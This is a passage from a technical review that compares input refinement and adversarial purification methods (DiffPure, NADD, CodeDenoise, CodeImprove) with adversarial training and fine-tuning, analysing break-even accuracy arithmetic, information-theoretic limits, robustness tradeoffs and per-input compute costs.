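None of the purifiers improved on the network alone in this comparison, and they did considerably worse when the attacker could try repeatedly. A network that has learned to classify attacked images correctly has less to gain from purification, which can still damage the image.

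The protection from adversarial training depends on the kind of alteration used in training. Kassis and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, against the smooth perceptual attack, which makes a different kind of alteration. They measured a robust accuracy of 0.78%.

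## What refinement costs in accuracy and time

Refinement can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking the system, because the refiner may turn right answers into wrong ones. It also takes computing time for every input, whereas retraining takes time only once.

### Counting corrections and new errors

Suppose a base model has accuracy a. Refinement corrects a share C of all its errors and spoils a share M of its right answers. Errors make up 1 − a of the inputs and right answers make up a, so the new accuracy is

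a′ = a + (1 − a)C − aM.

Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)C is larger than aM, which means

C/M > a/(1 − a).

This condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table gives the correction rate a refiner needs to break even if it spoils 1% of right answers.

| Accuracy of the base model | a/(1 − a) | Correction rate needed |
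|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 63% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 84% | 5.3 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 19% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

The formula reproduces published results. Tian and colleagues tested CodeDenoise with CodeBERT on half of the defect prediction test set, where CodeBERT's accuracy was 85.66%. CodeDenoise corrected 22.47% of the errors and spoiled 0.24% of the right answers, so the new accuracy should be

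85.66% + 3.222% − 0.206% = 88.676%.

The reported figure is 88.68%. The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, which corrected 5.98% of the errors on these programs and made 0.59% of the correct answers wrong. The corrections raised accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, but the new errors lowered it by 0.51.

Even a very low spoiling rate matters when the base model is accurate. GraphCodeBERT correctly classified 97.76% of the Java programs in a task with 250 classes. CodeDenoise corrected 23.21% of the errors, which raised accuracy by 0.52 percentage points. It also spoiled 0.25% of the correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.24 points and canceled nearly half of that gain.

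By this condition, CodeDenoise would have lowered accuracy on defect prediction if it had refined every input. Without the validator, it spoiled 13.32% of correct predictions. Because the model's accuracy was about 84%, CodeDenoise would have had to correct 13.32% × 84/16, or about 70%, of all errors to break even, but it could correct only 40.67%.

For fixed C and M, refinement helps only if the base model's accuracy is below C/(C + M). With these two rates, the limit is about 75%, and a model with 70% accuracy would gain 2.9 percentage points. But the rates probably vary between models, since models get different inputs wrong.

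The same limit appears in research on self-correction, in which a language model revises its own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how often a model keeps a right answer (1 − M) and how often it corrects a wrong one (C). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy converges to C/(C + M) over repeated rounds, whatever the starting accuracy. With C = 20% and M = 5%, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round, but one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%.

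In experiments with eight models and eight data sets, accuracy over five rounds closely matched this prediction. A refiner's rates might not stay constant, because most of the errors left for a second round would be ones it had already failed to correct.

The break-even condition weights every answer equally. If a new error does k times as much harm as a correction does good, C/M has to exceed k · a/(1 − a). In vulnerability detection, for example, missing a flaw the model originally found may do much more harm than removing a false alarm does good.

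### Correction rates with different denominators

The C in the formula is a share of all errors, but Rathnasuriya and colleagues count only detected errors in CodeImprove's correction rates. Their 39.9% for CodeBERT on vulnerability detection therefore has to be multiplied by the 70.4% of errors that the validator detected, which gives C = 28.1%. With a spoiling rate of 2.6%, the formula then gives

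62.74% + 10.47% − 1.63% = 71.58%,

close to the reported 71.52%. Using 39.9% as C would give 75.98%, more than four points too high.

CodeImprove's spoiling rate uses yet another denominator, which is all right answers, including the many that the validator never flagged. Dividing this rate by the share of right answers that were flagged gives the risk that the refiner will spoil a right answer it receives. The last column of the table below shows these risks.

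| Task | Model | Flagged errors corrected | Flagged right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 39.9% | 19% |
| | RoBERTa | 36.2% | 13% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 23.1% | 15% |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 32.8% | 33% |
| | RoBERTa | 32.2% | 32% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 27.2% | 42% |

On defect prediction, CodeImprove was at least about as likely to make a flagged right answer wrong as to correct a flagged wrong one. One reason is that the task has four classes, so any change of label spoils a right answer, but only one of the three possible changes corrects a wrong one. CodeImprove still raised accuracy because its validator flagged about four wrong answers from CodeBERT for every right one. A refiner with the same correction rate but a less selective validator could lower the model's accuracy.

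### Why changing the input can help at all

It may seem odd that a program without access to the correct answer can improve the result just by changing the input. The explanation has four premises:

1. Processing an input adds no information about its label.
2. An ideal classifier would therefore gain nothing from refinement.
3. The base model is not ideal.
4. The refiner brings knowledge from its own training, which helps it put the input into a form that the base model handles better.

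The first premise is the data processing inequality,

I(x; y) ≥ I(r(x); y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The refined input r(x) can't contain more information about the label y than the original input x does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that this holds only when there are no additional sources of information. If a system asks the user what an ambiguous request means, the reply can add information that the input lacked.

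The second premise follows from the definition of an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given x. The refined system f(r(x)) is also a classifier of x, so it can't be more accurate than the ideal one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that this holds even if f is ideal for refined inputs.

Real classifiers can't use all the information in an input. If someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, no information is lost, but a classifier trained on normal photographs will fail. Unshuffling the pixels adds no information but restores the classifier's accuracy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a limited observer can compute. Unlike mutual information, this usable information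 can increase through processing.

Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much processing can help when training data are limited. In their model, each class is a cloud of points with d features and normally distributed noise. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from N examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Its error rate is approximately

Q(√S / √((d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1)),

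where S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The processing step reduces the number of features from d to k without reducing the distance between the true centres, so the new error rate has k in place of d.

With S = 4, d = 1,000 and N = 100, the error rate is about 9.2%. Reducing the data to 100 features lowers it to 3.0%, while an ideal classifier has an error rate of 2.3%. With 10,000 examples per class, the error rate is about 2.3% with or without the reduction, because the classifier is close to ideal even without it.

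Turgeman and Tirer also prove that a program can learn this reduction from unlabelled data. This supports the fourth premise, since a processing step can bring in knowledge from data the classifier never used. But they train the classifier on the processed data, so their result doesn't directly cover a fixed base model. They consider that case easier to explain, because moving unusual inputs closer to the model's training data should obviously help.

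The fourth premise fits most refiners in earlier sections. A diffusion model has learned what ordinary images look like, and CodeDenoise's fill-in model has learned which names appear in programs that the base model classifies correctly. Voting over cropped images is an exception because it needs no trained refiner. Its extra knowledge comes from the designer, who knows that cropping an image usually doesn't change its label, and the improvement also depends on running the base model several times.

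### Training the same knowledge into the base model

In principle, engineers could often train the refiner's knowledge into the base model instead of refining inputs at run time. The refined system maps inputs to answers, so a large enough network could learn to imitate it from examples labelled with its outputs, f(r(x)). Refinement therefore has no higher accuracy limit than training does.

Experiments with adversarial images support the objection. In the results Wesego and Rooshenas collected for one large network design on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 88.75% clean and 69.03% robust accuracy in 2021. In 2023, adversarial training with images from a better diffusion model raised these figures to 92.97% and 72.46%, without a purifier at run time.

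For code, Tian and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the base model on programs that CodeDenoise has refined, but leave this for future work. Their comparison with fine-tuning does not test this, because they fine-tuned the classifiers on additional labelled programs rather than refined ones.

The remaining arguments for refinement are practical. The owner of a system may lack access to the model's weights, or may have to repeat expensive safety tests after every change to them. A separate refiner is also easy to switch off, and one diffusion model can serve several image classifiers. This last advantage is smaller for code, where CodeDenoise trains a separate fill-in model for every base model and CodeImprove trains new layers for every base model and task.

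### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, because it teaches the model to ignore features that an attacker could easily alter, even if they are useful on ordinary inputs. A refiner instead loses accuracy by changing inputs that the base model already handled correctly.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that this loss is unavoidable for some data distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states informally that one classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak features, but every robust classifier has to ignore those features and is therefore less accurate.

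A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to reverse. It also has 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and gives the right class 99.87% of the time. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 toward the other class, the average's accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

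Later work qualifies the result. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists methods that reduce the conflict, including training objectives that balance the two kinds of accuracy and using extra unlabelled data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reports Nakkiran's view that accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. The network trained with better generated images improved on both measures, so at least part of the loss in earlier networks was avoidable.

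Where the theorem applies, it limits refined systems too. A refined system is still a classifier of x, so to be robust in the example above, it must also give up the weak features. A validator can reduce the number of correct answers a refiner makes wrong on ordinary inputs, but it can't prevent the loss of accuracy from giving up those features.

Purifiers can also trade clean accuracy for robustness. Nguyen and colleagues varied the point at which NADD stops pulling the image back towards the input. When it never stopped, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's alteration. Stopping earlier made the system more robust but lowered clean accuracy. However, strengthening TARO's guidance at first raised both clean and robust accuracy.

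How much a loss of clean accuracy matters depends on how often attacks occur. Wesego and Rooshenas list these figures for a smaller CIFAR-10 network:

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Standard network with DiffPure | 91.41% | 51.25% |
| Adversarially trained network (2021) | 87.51% | 66.01% |

If attackers altered a share q of the images, the overall accuracy would be (1 − q) times the clean accuracy plus q times the robust accuracy. By these figures, the standard network has the highest overall accuracy when q is below about 6%, DiffPure when q is between 6% and 21%, and the adversarially trained network when q is higher. DiffPure's range would be narrower under the stronger attacks used in later studies. If a security team considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake, the robust systems become preferable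 at lower values of q.

### Time per input

Published running times differ by a factor of about a hundred. The table includes a purifier by Lee and Kim that adds and removes noise in several runs. Nguyen and colleagues timed it alongside NADD and DiffPure.

| Method | Input | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| CodeDenoise | program | 0.48 |
| Latent shift | program | 2–3 |
| CodeImprove | flagged program | 49.9–59.4 |
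| NADD | ImageNet photograph | 1.08 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet photograph | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim, one run | ImageNet photograph | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | ImageNet photograph | 46.98 |

The code and image figures come from very different hardware. The purifiers ran on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, while CodeDenoise and CodeImprove ran on much older consumer cards. Rathnasuriya and Yang, who reported the latent shift figure, consider it fast enough for real-time use. CodeImprove's 50 to 59 seconds would be too slow for a programmer waiting in an editor, but could be acceptable for an overnight scan.

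NADD is about four times faster than DiffPure, mainly because it takes 29 denoising steps instead of 100. The paper describes NADD as 47 times faster than the previous best method, the eight-run version of Lee and Kim's purifier, but the published times give a factor of about 43.

Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO purified 128 CIFAR-10 images in 1.38 seconds on an A100, another data-centre card, or about 0.01 seconds per image. That run used only five optimisation steps. Their main robustness tests used 20 steps and 20 purified copies of each image, which is 80 times as much work and would take roughly 0.9 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 images are also far smaller than the ImageNet photographs in the table.

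The computing time needed for each additional right answer varies widely. With CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, CodeImprove flagged about 950 of the 2,732 test programs, so rewriting them would take 13 to 16 hours. This produced about 240 more right answers, or one for every three to four minutes of computing. CodeDenoise takes 0.48 seconds per input on average, which works out at about 16 seconds per additional right answer for CodeBERT on defect prediction. For a GraphCodeBERT classifier that was already 98.36% accurate, the figure is about four minutes, because CodeDenoise raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

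### Compared with the time for retraining

Tian and colleagues report that CodeDenoise took 35.98 hours for all 18 classifiers and fine-tuning took 133.22 hours. The CodeDenoise total works out to almost exactly 0.48 seconds for each of the roughly 270,000 inputs, so it apparently leaves out the time needed to train the fill-in models. CodeDenoise also takes more time with every new input, while fine-tuning happens once. At that rate, CodeDenoise would take 133.22 hours to process about a million inputs, or 55,500 per classifier, which a busy service could receive quickly.

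CodeImprove reaches this point much sooner. Rathnasuriya and colleagues compare the time needed for retraining with the 15 to 21 minutes needed to train CodeImprove's extra layers, but rewriting 15 to 25 flagged programs takes as long as training those layers. Fine-tuning took an average of 7.4 hours per classifier in the CodeDenoise experiments. If it took as long for CodeImprove's base models, rewriting would take more time than fine-tuning after only 450 to 530 flagged programs.

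Retraining requires labelled data as well as computing time. In the CodeDenoise experiments, fine-tuning needed labels for 3,382 programs for defect prediction and 50,000 for the largest task. None of these studies estimates the cost of labelling. Labels are cheap when a program can generate them, for example by running code against tests, but expensive when a security expert has to examine every function. Refinement is therefore most likely to save money when labels are expensive and the system handles few inputs.
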